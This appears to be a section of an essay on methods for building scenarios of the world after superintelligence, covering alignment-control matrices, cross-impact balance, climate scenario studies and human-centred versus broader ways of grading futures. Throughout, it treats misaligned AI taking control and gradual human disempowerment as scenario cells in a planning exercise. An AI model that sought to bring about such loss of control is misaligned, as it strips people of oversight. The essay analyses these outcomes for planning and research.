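Druzin and colleagues complain that people often confuse the problems of control and alignment. Their table crosses the two and describes a possible world for every cell, so the questions clearly differ in meaning. But the answer to one can still make a particular answer to the other much more likely.

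### Four squares with unequal odds

Suppose a planner gives even odds to alignment and even odds to lasting human control. She also thinks humans would have a 90% chance of staying in control of an aligned superintelligence and a 10% chance with a misaligned one.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans in control** | 45% | 5% |
| **AIs in control** | 5% | 45% |

If the axes were independent, every cell would have a probability of 25%. The matrix has four equal squares whether or not they are independent. A reader who takes equal squares to mean equal odds will think a benign AI ruler five times as likely as the planner does, and a misaligned one only a little more than half as likely as the planner does. By the sum of squares used for counting powers, the four probabilities are as concentrated as 2.4 equal ones, so the matrix contains little more variety than a list of two scenarios.

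The small cells still belong in the matrix. If people can control a misaligned AI, they have a second chance, and some safety research aims to make that outcome more likely. If such research raised the chance of controlling a misaligned AI from 10% to 40%, the second-chance cell would grow from 5% to 20%, and the worst cell would shrink from 45% to 30%. The planner needs to know about the link between misalignment and loss of control because weakening it may be the most useful thing she can do.

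Averaging people's answers can hide a link between the axes. Suppose one expert thinks a single power would make alignment more likely, because nobody would have to race. This expert gives 45% each to a single power with aligned AI and several powers with misaligned AI, and 5% to each of the other two combinations. Another expert thinks a single power would be secretive and careless, and reverses these numbers. The average is 25% for every combination, which makes polarity and alignment look independent even though both experts think they are linked.

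Adding dimensions to a scheme also adds possible links between them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions, including intent, reach and linearity. Seven dimensions form 21 pairs, any of which could be linked. Few writers could keep track of 21 possible links while also telling a story, so there is a case for checking them systematically.

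### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, the method CFG used, planners can systematically rule out combinations. They compare each answer with every answer on the other dimensions, identify the pairs that can't occur together, and remove every combination that contains such a pair.

Checking pairs of answers from different dimensions takes much less work than checking every full combination. Four dimensions with four answers each have 256 combinations but only 96 such pairs, and the gap widens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

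Four axes with two answers each, such as polarity, control, alignment and principal, give 16 combinations and 24 pairs of answers from different axes. If planners decide that people could never keep a misaligned superintelligence under control for a century, they can rule out the pair "misaligned" and "under human control". This removes four combinations and leaves 12.

The drawback is that planners must rate each pair of answers as either possible or impossible, even when the pair is very unlikely. If they choose "impossible" here, they exclude the second-chance world. The method also misses small effects that add up. Three of the answers in a combination might each make the fourth slightly less likely, and together make it very unlikely, although no pair is contradictory.

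### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance, which Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, deals with both problems by replacing the strike-outs with scores. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a web page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre that developed the method, lists energy, climate and sustainability as typical fields of use. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it as a way to find possible stable futures. It is therefore well suited to studying the aftermath of superintelligence, which by definition has to last.

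Experts first score how strongly each answer, if it came true, would promote or restrict each answer to the other questions. They usually work on a scale from −3 to +3. The test then has three steps:

1. Choose one answer to every question.
2. For each question, add up the scores that the answers chosen elsewhere give to each of its possible answers.
3. Keep the combination only if every chosen answer has the highest total for its question, or ties for it.

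The scores in the next table are illustrative guesses, not estimates from an expert panel. Each question has only two answers, so one number is enough. A positive score means a push towards the answer at the top of the column, and a negative score means a push towards its opposite. "Meant for" refers to the developers' intentions.

| If this is true | One power | Humans in control | Aligned | Meant for a few |
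|---|---|---|---|---|
| One power | – | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Many powers | – | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Humans in control | 0 | – | +2 | 0 |
| AIs in control | +1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned | 0 | +1 | – | 0 |
| Misaligned | 0 | −3 | – | 0 |
| Meant for a few | +2 | +1 | −2 | – |
| Meant for everyone | −2 | 0 | +2 | – |

Each score rests on an argument. A world with many powers scores −2 for human control because competition pushes rivals to hand decisions to AIs. The −2 and +2 in the alignment column assume that a small group would develop its AI in secret, while a project for everyone would have many people checking it.

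Consider the world that many people hope for, with many powers, humans in control, and aligned AI that serves everyone:

- For polarity, the other answers add up to 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, which favours many powers, as chosen.
- For control, they add up to −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, which favours AIs, although the planners chose humans.
- For alignment, they add up to −1 + 2 + 2 = +3, which favours aligned AI, as chosen.
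- For the principal, they add up to −1 + 0 + 0 = −1, which favours everyone, as chosen.

The combination fails on control alone. Alignment supports human control in this world, but competition works against it more strongly. With these scores, only three of the 16 combinations pass:

- One power, humans in control, aligned AI meant for a few: an oligarchy with obedient machines.
- One power, AIs in control, misaligned AI meant for a few: a small group has lost control of its own creation.
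- Many powers, AIs in control, aligned AI meant for everyone: people live well, but they no longer decide very much.

All three pair either one power with a few beneficiaries or many powers with benefits for everyone. If the scores were right, polarity and principal would be a single axis, and the planners could drop either without losing a stable world.

A combination that fails can still be a stage on the way to one that passes. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an analyst keeps updating the answers according to the scores until they settle on one scenario or repeat in a small cycle. The hoped-for world settles after a single change, when control passes from humans to AIs, which is a simple version of gradual disempowerment. The paper also adds random shocks to test whether a scenario survives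 when the world departs from what the scores imply.

The result is sensitive to particular guesses. If competition's effect on control were scored 0 instead of −2, the hoped-for world would pass and the version run by AIs would no longer pass. In this table, the disagreement between Mowshowitz and Davidson is about that one cell. Mowshowitz expects a continuous pull towards AI control and would presumably keep the −2, while Davidson's reply to the gradual disempowerment argument suggests a score nearer zero.

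If the planners instead keep the −2 but decide that a project meant for everyone is no easier to align, its +2 becomes 0. Revising that one guess replaces a fairly good world, the benign one run by AIs, with one of the worst, a rivalry among misaligned AIs.

### The climate panel's missing futures

The best evidence that choosing scenarios by intuition leaves out possible worlds comes from climate research. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions over the 21st century. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* sorts them into four families, each with its own storyline. In the A2 family, for example, regions rely on themselves, population keeps rising, and technology advances slowly and unevenly. The A1 family is split into three groups by whether the world gets its energy mostly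 from fossil fuels, mostly from other sources, or from a balance of the two.

Until shortly before publication, A1 had separate groups for coal and gas. A session in Kathmandu in March 2000 merged them into one fossil-intensive group. The IPCC describes all the scenarios as "equally sound".

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested that description in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. They used cross-impact balance to score the official storylines for internal consistency. They also generated and ranked a very large number of other combinations of the same kinds of assumption, which showed what the writers of the official storylines could have chosen.

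The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. The official set also underrepresented storylines in which the world develops in a highly carbon-intensive way.

In *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer gives more detail about the test, which she began in her doctoral research. Some official scenarios described trends that reinforce themselves and could last for decades. Others were unstable and made more sense as transitions, so she concluded that the scenarios were not equally plausible accounts of the long term. The group of scenarios that moves away from fossil fuels became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy, so she recommended including energy and emissions policy as explicit factors.

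Very carbon-intensive futures missing from the official set did better. They were perfectly consistent, and remained so when Schweizer changed the scores. Some might have higher emissions than any future in the official set. Schweizer thinks forecasters overlook such futures because they imagine worlds too close to current trends. She also points out that actual emissions had recently been following the highest rates the panel considered.

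That match is striking but shouldn't be given too much weight, because emissions growth slowed in the 2010s. A consistent future would sustain itself if it arrived, but the test doesn't show how likely it is to arrive. The case against the official set doesn't depend on the match, because a planner who wanted to test sea defences needed to see the high-emissions worlds even if they were improbable.

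### Screening 1.5 million combinations

Researchers later applied the method before choosing scenarios rather than after. Climate scientists were planning a new set, sorted by how hard it would be to cut emissions on one axis and how hard it would be to adapt to a changing climate on the other. A survey of 74 experts, 25 of whom replied in time, led to a list of 13 factors, including population, income per person, extreme poverty and the quality of governance. Each factor could follow a low, medium or high trend, giving 3^13 (1,594,323) combinations.

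Nineteen experts then supplied the scores, each within their own field. A full set needed 1,404 scores. Software rated every combination for inconsistency, from 0 for the most consistent to 93 or more for the least, and the researchers kept the 1,000 most consistent, rated 0 to 9.

When the researchers placed these 1,000 on the two axes, 850 fell along the diagonal, where both challenges were low, both medium or both high. The axes were strongly linked, much like alignment and control in the planner's example. A drawing with equal areas would not have shown this link.

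The other 150 were still worth finding. In one group of them, innovation is strong but governance is poor. The world cuts its emissions, but incomes and education improve too slowly for many people to cope with the remaining climate change. Few people would think of this combination unaided, since it seems natural to assume that a world able to cut its emissions would also help people adapt.

The researchers had enough scores to run the analysis with two separate panels. Both panels linked poor governance to difficulty in adapting. Only one produced the result about innovation, so that finding is less secure. The classification also changed when the researchers weighted the factors differently.

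Consistency alone is not a good way to pick a short list. Of the 1,000 most consistent scenarios, most had medium trends for most of the factors that affect adaptation, so a planner who took the top five might get five similar ones. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, made this point about the earlier test. He thought cross-impact balance would be useful for the next climate scenarios, and more useful when combined with techniques that make scenarios differ.

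### Kilian and colleagues' study of advanced AI

No comparable screening exists for the aftermath of superintelligence. The nearest attempt is a morphological study, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which divides the future of advanced AI into 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, including how capable AI becomes, how fast it improves and how widely it spreads. Three concern competition and the main risks. The other five concern control, including safety techniques, governance, and who builds the first advanced system and where.

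Each dimension has three or four possible answers. Kilian and colleagues report 47 answers in total, but their lists contain 46, which is consistent with their count of 15,116,544 combinations (4^4 × 3^10).

They then asked people at universities, AI companies and risk organisations, and participants in online forums and conferences, to rate each answer. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Several respondents found impact hard to judge, which may explain the difference.

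Respondents gave the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. An AI arms race came next with 86. They gave a fast takeoff only 45 for likelihood. On the dimension closest to polarity, they gave 66 to a world where leading companies in several countries are level with each other, 49 to one where advanced AI is freely available, and 38 to one where a single laboratory or government programme has it.

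Those three answers are mutually exclusive, but their ratings add up to 153, so the ratings can't be probabilities. It would be a mistake to quote the 38 as a 38% chance of a single leader. If the ratings were scaled to total 100, the 38 would become about 25%.

Kilian and colleagues paired the answers across dimensions, averaged the ratings within each pair, and used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar values. Four classes of scenario came out:

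- In **Balancing Act**, countries turn inward, AI improves slowly, and misuse is the main danger. Advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- In **Accelerating Change**, technology giants gain power over states, and AI changes society faster than institutions can manage. Advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- In **Shadow Intelligent Networks**, general abilities emerge from many limited systems that communicate with one another, over the same period.
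- In **Emergence**, an arms race leads to a fast takeoff before 2042, inside a secretive programme outside the West. Respondents' ratings made this class the least likely and the most consequential.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 make the long wait in Balancing Act much less plausible than it was in 2022. But the timing is a minor problem, because planners could change the dates and keep the stories.

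A more serious problem is that the averages don't show whether two answers fit together. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 51 and a competitive takeoff had 55, so the pair received 53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed 51%, and it would be 28% if they were independent. The survey could not supply this information because Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each answer by itself. In cross-impact balance, experts provide it by scoring the effect of one answer on another.

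The study calculates correlations between dimensions from respondents' ratings. Some are very high, such as 0.994 between the two dimensions that deal with risk. But ratings can be correlated even when the events they describe would not be, for example if some respondents rate everything high and others rate everything low.

The lack of a proper consistency test shows in the Accelerating Change scenario, where safety standards and governance improve even as monopolies grow and rival blocs compete. Kilian and colleagues welcome this unusual combination. It may be a real discovery, like the climate world with strong innovation and poor governance, or the clustering may have combined conditions that would never last together. Cross-impact scores could have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

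The four classes also run roughly from lowest to highest impact, so the 14 dimensions reduce to something close to a single axis. A separate analysis of the ratings found two groups of answers, one with slow progress and widely spread AI, the other with fast progress and a single leader. This is weak evidence that respondents thought speed and concentration go together. If they were right, speed and polarity would not be independent enough to make good axes for a matrix, although CFG's public page uses a similar pair.

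Kilian and colleagues present their work as exploration rather than prediction, and they acknowledge that some of their 14 dimensions depend on others. The dimensions are valuable as a checklist, because someone who starts with polarity and alignment may never ask whether the first advanced system will come from a company, an army or a lone programmer. But none of them concerns whom the AI serves, and the scenarios cover how advanced AI arrives in much more detail than the order that follows.

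### The case for short, intuitive sets

Defenders of intuitive methods reply that the scores are judgements too. A −2 for competition is someone's opinion, but the arithmetic can make it look like a measurement. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* lists other common complaints, including bias, inconsistent scoring, the time required and dependence on a few experts, and proposes gathering judgements from a crowd. This would reduce the influence of one person's unusual opinions, but it would not correct a mistake that most people share.

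This reply is stronger for superintelligence than for climate. Ten of the 13 climate factors could be expressed in numbers, and several had decades of data. Nobody has seen a world after superintelligence, so a panel scoring the effect of polarity on alignment would have little to go on except arguments. Each score also covers only two answers at a time, so it can't easily represent the idea that competition is dangerous only when attack is easier than defence.

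Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that cross-impact balance is more objective than traditional approaches, though they also consider whether all seven suit scenario work. The method is useful to planners because a critic can find a score she disputes, change it and run the test again. An intuitive scenario depends on the same judgements, but its author may never have written them down, in which case a critic can't test them this way.

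The time needed for scoring is a less serious objection than it seems. In the climate study, every expert who took part in a workshop completed 108 scores in an hour or less, so a full set of 1,404 would take about 13 hours of experts' time. Finding the experts and agreeing on definitions takes much longer, but a careful intuitive exercise also requires much of that work.

Short sets have one clear advantage, because people can remember four stories but can't plan with a thousand. A computer search can still produce a short set. The screening of 1.5 million combinations ended in five brief sketches, one for each region of the space. Planners can have a computer search for stable worlds, choose a few that differ, and then use their intuition, which is well suited to working out what it would be like to live in them.

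A team can check in an afternoon whether its axes are independent, since even four axes have only six pairs. For each pair, it can ask whether knowing the outcome on one axis would change its probabilities for the other. If so, the team can write a probability in each cell of the matrix, so that nobody assumes the cells are equally likely because they are the same size.

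## Worlds that human-centred schemes leave out

Even independent, well-defined axes can miss most of what matters about a world. Tegmark's twelve scenarios, Aaronson and Barak's tree and the five-step survey scale classify futures mainly by what happens to humans. They put two futures in the same category if humans fare equally well in both, even if other beings fare very differently.

Isaac Grosof raised this objection in a comment on Aaronson and Barak's post. He felt no more tied to his own species than to any other beings that might one day exist. To him, Singularia is a future in which some kind of being has an "interesting, fulfilling, joyous life". Paperclipalypse is one in which nothing interesting, fulfilling or joyous ever happens again, because the AIs die out too, can't have such experiences or don't want them.

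If AIs wiped out humanity and then filled the galaxy with music, friendship and science, all of which they enjoyed, the result would be Paperclipalypse by Aaronson and Barak's definitions but Singularia by Grosof's. Grosof's definition also has a gap, because it requires only that somebody lives well. A world of ten billion happy humans and a trillion miserable machines would therefore also count as Singularia.

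The Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to new groups, distinguishes population risks from quality risks. Population risks threaten the number of individuals in the long-term future, and extinction is the most extreme of them. Quality risks threaten how good those individuals' lives are. Human-centred schemes cover both kinds of risk for humans but usually leave out both for other species.

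### Digital minds and animals

Suppose every family has a digital assistant that cooks, teaches the children and keeps the accounts. Humans are rich, safe, happy and in charge, but the assistants are sentient and hate their work. Tegmark's six questions would get the same answers whether the assistants hated their work or loved it. In Aaronson and Barak's Futurama, only a few fringe thinkers treat AI systems as sentient. If they are right, this otherwise pleasant society could depend on forced labour.

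The forced labourers could soon outnumber everyone else. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and that companies can keep adding hardware as long as its output pays for it. A company that started with 1,000 digital workers and doubled their number every month would have more than eight billion after 23 months, about as many as there are humans today. It would also be hard to say how many lives that is, because philosophers disagree about whether a thousand identical programs having the same pleasant afternoon add up to a thousand good afternoons or one.

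The paper also considers "super-beneficiaries", minds that gain far more wellbeing from the same resources than a human can. Even with the same moral status as a human, such a mind would have a much stronger claim on those resources. The idea that a being could have a higher moral status than a human is more controversial. If super-beneficiaries are possible, a human-centred ranking could put worlds in the wrong order, because the best use of a galaxy might not involve humans.

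Animals could fare as badly as they do now, but on a larger scale. People slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year, many after a life in close confinement. If people settled a hundred planets and farmed each as they farm Earth, they would raise and slaughter a hundred times as many animals. A survey respondent who considered only the impact on humanity could still call the expansion extremely good.

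In a comment on Aaronson's *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, a reader called Tyson used hummingbirds, which have existed for about 22 million years, to represent the rest of life on Earth. He asked whether AI-Fizzle, Futurama or AI-Dystopia could continue on Earth for even a million years without a significant risk of wiping them out. He thought a superintelligence might find it easier than people do to live alongside hummingbirds, because living things make up a tiny fraction of the matter in space and it could expand elsewhere.

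Another reader, Mitchell Porter, replied that the usual way to stop favouring humans is to give moral weight to all suffering. This conflicts with preserving wild nature, which is full of suffering. Tyson answered that a standard based on suffering could, in the extreme, make it right to kill everything with a nervous system. So people who stop favouring humans can still disagree about how to grade a world. An Earth covered in thriving rainforest might come near the top of Tyson's ranking and near the bottom of one that counts only suffering.

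### Successors and mergers

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, the Forethought researcher Fin Moorhouse describes two views of what should follow AGI. People with a "humanity forever" view want the future to carry on recognisably human values. A civilisation run by AIs might seem empty to them even if it reflected deeply on morality and did nothing humans would find offensive. People with a "worthy successor" view think a great future has to be radically different from the present, perhaps even in who lives in it. Moorhouse expects both groups to want to prevent obvious catastrophes but to disagree profoundly about what comes next.

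Consciousness matters a great deal to that disagreement. If humans died out and unconscious machines kept building cities that nobody would experience, most people in both groups would probably see a disaster. If the machines were conscious and flourishing, only the first group would. A single category for human extinction therefore combines a world that nearly everybody rejects with one that some people hope for.

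If people merge with machines instead, it becomes unclear whether humanity has died out. Suppose the future population consists of one billion unmodified humans, five billion people with computers in their brains and fifty billion uploads. If only unmodified humans count as human, humanity has shrunk by almost 90% from today's roughly eight billion. If people with brain computers also count, it has shrunk by a quarter, and if uploads count too, it has grown sevenfold. A forecaster estimating the chance of human survival therefore has to define "human" first.

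Sorting by who is in control may not help either. Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, argues that civilisations run by humans, by AIs and by aliens could all converge on "optimized futures", roughly those in which technology is close to its limits. If so, a control axis would separate worlds that end up much alike. But two civilisations could reach the same technological limits and still treat the minds within them very differently, so control would stop mattering only if their values converged too.

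### Regions and other civilisations

Most schemes give the whole world one label. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a "liberal pluralist" future in which groups live under different social orders and anyone may leave a group whose order they dislike. A label that averages across groups can badly misrepresent such a world. If half its inhabitants lived in paradise and the other half in torment, a respondent who averaged the two might choose "more or less neutral".

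A pluralist world is also hard to place on the polarity axis. To protect the right to leave, some authority must be able to overrule every region, and nobody can leave that authority's reach. The world is therefore a singleton in its top-level government, although its residents experience it as a patchwork of societies. In the far future, the right to leave may not mean much. A traveller to another star might find on arrival that the society she had chosen no longer existed, and a digital mind can't leave at all if somebody else controls the computer it runs on.

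The essay also describes "cosmic bargains", in which humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from its AI successors in return for survival and a good life within that share. If humans received 1% of the galaxies and lived well there, the outcome would count as a success under a human-centred scheme, whatever happened in the other 99%.

Some of those galaxies may be inhabited. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, but that a civilisation spreading from Earth would eventually meet them. An AI could keep every human happy and still harm the aliens it met. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a paper by Bostrom, argues that humanity most likely exists within a "cosmic host", whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences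 or the makers of a simulation. Bostrom compares ignoring the host's norms to a person selfishly pursuing only his own interests.

Nobody has detected such a host, and basing policy on guesses about what it wants would be unwise. But a typology that covers expansion across galaxies should at least include harm to others.

### A scale that doesn't ask who is in charge

Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger proposed a scale for grading futures regardless of whether humans run them. It covers everything in the part of the universe that a civilisation from Earth could reach before meeting other civilisations' borders.

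| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious human civilisations, much better than today's |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than empty space, and with a lot of conscious experience |
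| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares applied the scale to four cases: humans with an aligned superintelligence, humans who somehow never build one, aliens who take over with an AI that serves them, and a misaligned AI that humans built. Even a future run by aliens can earn a high grade, but he expects a misaligned AI to do drastically worse than a random alien species would.

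He also expects humans without superintelligence to do drastically worse than a friendly superintelligence would, partly because they couldn't defend themselves. His off-the-cuff estimate is a 50% chance that aliens would overpower them, a 30% chance that an alien-built AI would, and a 20% chance that they would keep their part of the universe. On this view, a world where humans stay in control by giving up superintelligence is neither especially good nor likely to last.

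The scale separates futures that the survey's "extremely bad" category groups together. A universe of unconscious machines is Unconscious Meh, while one full of tortured minds is a dystopia. The scale has no clear place for a future with a moderate amount of conscious experience, which is neither "a lot" nor "little or none".

Soares and Bensinger define a good outcome without reference to humans, but people who apply their scale must still supply their own standard of value. *Visualizing Utopia* describes a future in which everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure at all times, and notes that many people find it so dull and uniform that they would consider it a dystopia. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could call this future a Strong Utopia, while someone else could call it Conscious Meh, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

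### What survival leaves undecided

A future can be much better than the present and still fall far short of the best possible future. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that this shortfall may matter as much as the risk of extinction.

MacAskill defines Surviving (S) as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. To illustrate, he sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which is close to his own views.

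- Removing every risk to survival would add (1 − S) × F, or 0.2 × 0.1, which is 2% of the best feasible value.
- Making the future as good as possible whenever civilisation survives would add S × (1 − F), or 0.8 × 0.9, which is 72%.

The second gain is 36 times as large as the first. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. The first gain may be even smaller, because a world that narrowly avoids disaster is more likely to be badly run. If such worlds reached 5% of the best feasible value, saving them all would add 1%.

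If MacAskill is right, human-centred schemes group together worlds whose differences in value matter most. Aaronson and Barak's Singularia, for example, could include both a future worth 10% of the best feasible one and a future worth 100%, as long as humans had unlimited abundance in both.

The argument depends heavily on F. The series calls views "fussy" if they count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and people with such views have a low F. Someone easier to please might set F at 90%. Removing the risks to survival would then add 18%, more than twice the 8% added by perfecting the future. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection, since it is unclear how much anyone can do now to raise F. He concludes only that the two kinds of work deserve broadly similar priority.

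Expressing value as a share of the best feasible future can also make good worlds sound bleak. Moorhouse warns that a future worth one part in 100,000 of the best might still be far better than the present, and that all its joy and freedom would be real. Planners who saw only the fraction might risk that world for a slim chance of a better one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching the best futures to sailing to a small island. A reader in the discussion thread objected to aiming at such a narrow target. He preferred to think of society as the ship, already drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship. He argued that if both approaches will probably miss the island, improving the ship at least makes life better on the way.

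MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and wants them to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. Such a society would probably face very little existential risk, leave room for many moral views, and reflect carefully before making important decisions. *Mapping Positive Visions* distinguishes visions of a destination from visions of a process for producing good outcomes. Viatopia is the second kind, so it doesn't fit naturally into a list of end states.

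MacAskill says little about futures that are worse than nothing, but he takes them seriously. He tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. With a weight of four, a world of ten billion happy humans would be worse than an empty one if it also contained more than 2.5 billion machines as unhappy as the humans were happy.

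### The case for judging by human interests

Supporters of human-centred schemes can reasonably argue that governments answer to their citizens, and that most people care more about their own species than about possible beings in distant galaxies, just as parents care more about their own children. Someone who believes that only biological beings can be persons would also reject digital minds as a moral concern. On any of these views, a scheme that leaves out nonhuman beings omits little that its users should act on.

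Human outcomes are also easier to identify. Except in the merger cases, experts who disagree about much else can agree on whether humans have died out, but they are very unlikely to agree on what share of the universe's potential value a future has achieved.

Another argument is that human control is a good proxy for everything else, because people who are alive, free and well informed can later improve the treatment of animals and machines. But this works only if they choose to, and factory farming grew up under human control, in many countries under elected governments. One commenter on *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* took a more extreme view, arguing that a superintelligence aligned with normal human values would look like an existential catastrophe because those values probably aren't good. That goes too far if the AI leaves people free to revise their values, but it is a fair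 warning against locking them in.

A human-centred scheme suits a ministry that wants to know how many citizens will have jobs, but it is a poor choice for anyone deciding what to build across the galaxy, since nearly everyone affected may be non-human.

Critics of broader schemes also argue that nobody can judge how good a world is for machines without a theory of consciousness, and there is no agreed theory. A trillion digital workers might be suffering terribly or feeling nothing at all, and even the inhabitants of that world might not be able to tell which. Consciousness therefore does not meet the requirement for a clear threshold.

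This is a serious problem for a survey, but much less so for a scenario set, which can treat consciousness as a critical uncertainty. Planners can describe one world where the workers feel and one where they don't, and ask which policies would be acceptable in both. The question matters even when the answer is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that a trillion workers can suffer, the expected number of sufferers is 100 billion, about twelve times the present human population. The objection is weaker still for animals, since few scientists doubt that mammals and birds can feel pain.

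### The coverage test

*60+ Possible Futures* now has 73 entries, so it is useful for testing how much other schemes cover. Even its headings are human-centred, since most sort the futures with AGI by whether "we" die or survive and how much "we" change. The next table classifies twelve of its entries under four schemes: Tegmark's twelve worlds, the five worlds, AI Impacts' survey scale, and the matrix of polarity and alignment from the earlier worked example. "None" means no category fits, and "or" means the description allows more than one.

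| Entry | What happens | Tegmark's worlds | Five worlds | Survey scale | Polarity and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious utility maximizer | An AI that feels nothing turns humans into paperclips | Conquerors | Paperclipalypse | Extremely bad | Machine monopoly |
| Conscious utility maximizer | The same, but the AI enjoys the paperclips | Conquerors | Paperclipalypse | Extremely bad | Machine monopoly |
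| Earth Loving AI | An AI kills humans, and other life on Earth benefits | Conquerors | Paperclipalypse | Extremely bad | Machine monopoly |
| Hedonium AI | An AI turns everything, humans included, into matter that feels maximum pleasure | Conquerors | Paperclipalypse | Extremely bad | Machine monopoly |
| Torturing AI | An AI tortures billions of copies of people for the rest of time | None | Paperclipalypse, loosely | Extremely bad | Machine monopoly |
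| Wireheading AI | An AI keeps humans in endless, passive bliss | None | Singularia or Paperclipalypse | Extremely good or extremely bad | Single steward or machine monopoly |
| Descendant AI | Humanlike AIs gradually replace humans, and most people are content | Descendants | Singularia or Paperclipalypse | Any step | Any cell |
| Human Simulation AI | Most people are conscious simulations that an AI runs for its own purposes | None | Singularia or Paperclipalypse | Any step | Single steward or machine monopoly |
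| Neuralink AI | Humans add computing power to their brains until they are the AGI | None | Futurama, AI-Dystopia or Singularia | None | None |
| Partly aligned AI | An AI mostly pursues its own goal, but spares enough for humans to have a lot of fun | None | Singularia | Extremely good | Single steward or machine monopoly |
| Multipolar Cohabition | Humans, robots, cyborgs and virtual humans trade and respect property | Libertarian utopia | Futurama or Singularia | Good or extremely good | Balance of powers |
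| Successful Treaty | Countries agree to limit computing power and never build AGI | None | AI-Fizzle | None | None |

Of the 48 placements, 25 are clear, 13 allow more than one answer and 10 have no answer. These entries were chosen because they are hard to place, so the failure rate for the whole list would probably be lower. Some placements are debatable. For example, a lenient reader might put Wireheading AI under Tegmark's benevolent dictator.

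The 25 clear placements are less reassuring than they look, because 16 of them belong to the first four entries, which every scheme groups together. Those four worlds have only human extinction in common. One contains no experience at all, another a single contented machine, another a planet full of wildlife, and the last a universe full of pleasure. Torturing AI also shares a survey step and a matrix cell with them, so a government relying on either scheme would treat endless torture as no worse than a quick death.

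Most of the ambiguous and missing placements arise because the schemes are built as if it were clear who counts as human. Tegmark would say humans have died out in Descendant AI, while the list's compiler files the entry under futures "in which we survive". For Human Simulation AI, the survey answer depends on whether simulated people belong to humanity and how well they live. Neuralink AI has no place on the survey scale because the question applies only if machines outperform human workers at everything, and in this world the workers keep up. It has no place in the matrix either, because there is no separate AI to align.

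Human-centred schemes also leave out partly aligned AI, for a related reason. Humans get what they want from a small part of the universe and the AI uses the rest for something else, so whether the AI counts as aligned depends on which part is being considered.

Two failures have other causes. Successful Treaty and 21 other entries in the list have no superintelligence, so the matrix has no cell for them. Wireheading AI involves only ordinary humans, but people disagree about whether endless bliss is good for them, and a broader definition of who counts wouldn't settle the disagreement.

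Soares and Bensinger's grades would separate several of the merged worlds. The unconscious maximiser would be Unconscious Meh, the conscious one probably Conscious Meh, and the torturer at least a Weak Dystopia. The grade for Earth Loving AI would depend on how much wild animals suffer, and the grade for Hedonium AI on whether pleasure alone makes a life good. The grades would work best alongside the matrix, because they leave out who holds power and how anyone might change course.

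The list also has gaps. Only Earth Loving AI concerns the fate of other life on Earth. Aliens destroy or sabotage humanity in two entries, but no entry describes what an AI from Earth might do to aliens. The list also has no entry in which humans prosper while digital minds suffer. The closest is Sandboxed Virtual World AI, in which people watch virtual humans inside a simulation and adopt whatever inventions they like, but the entry doesn't describe how the virtual humans live.
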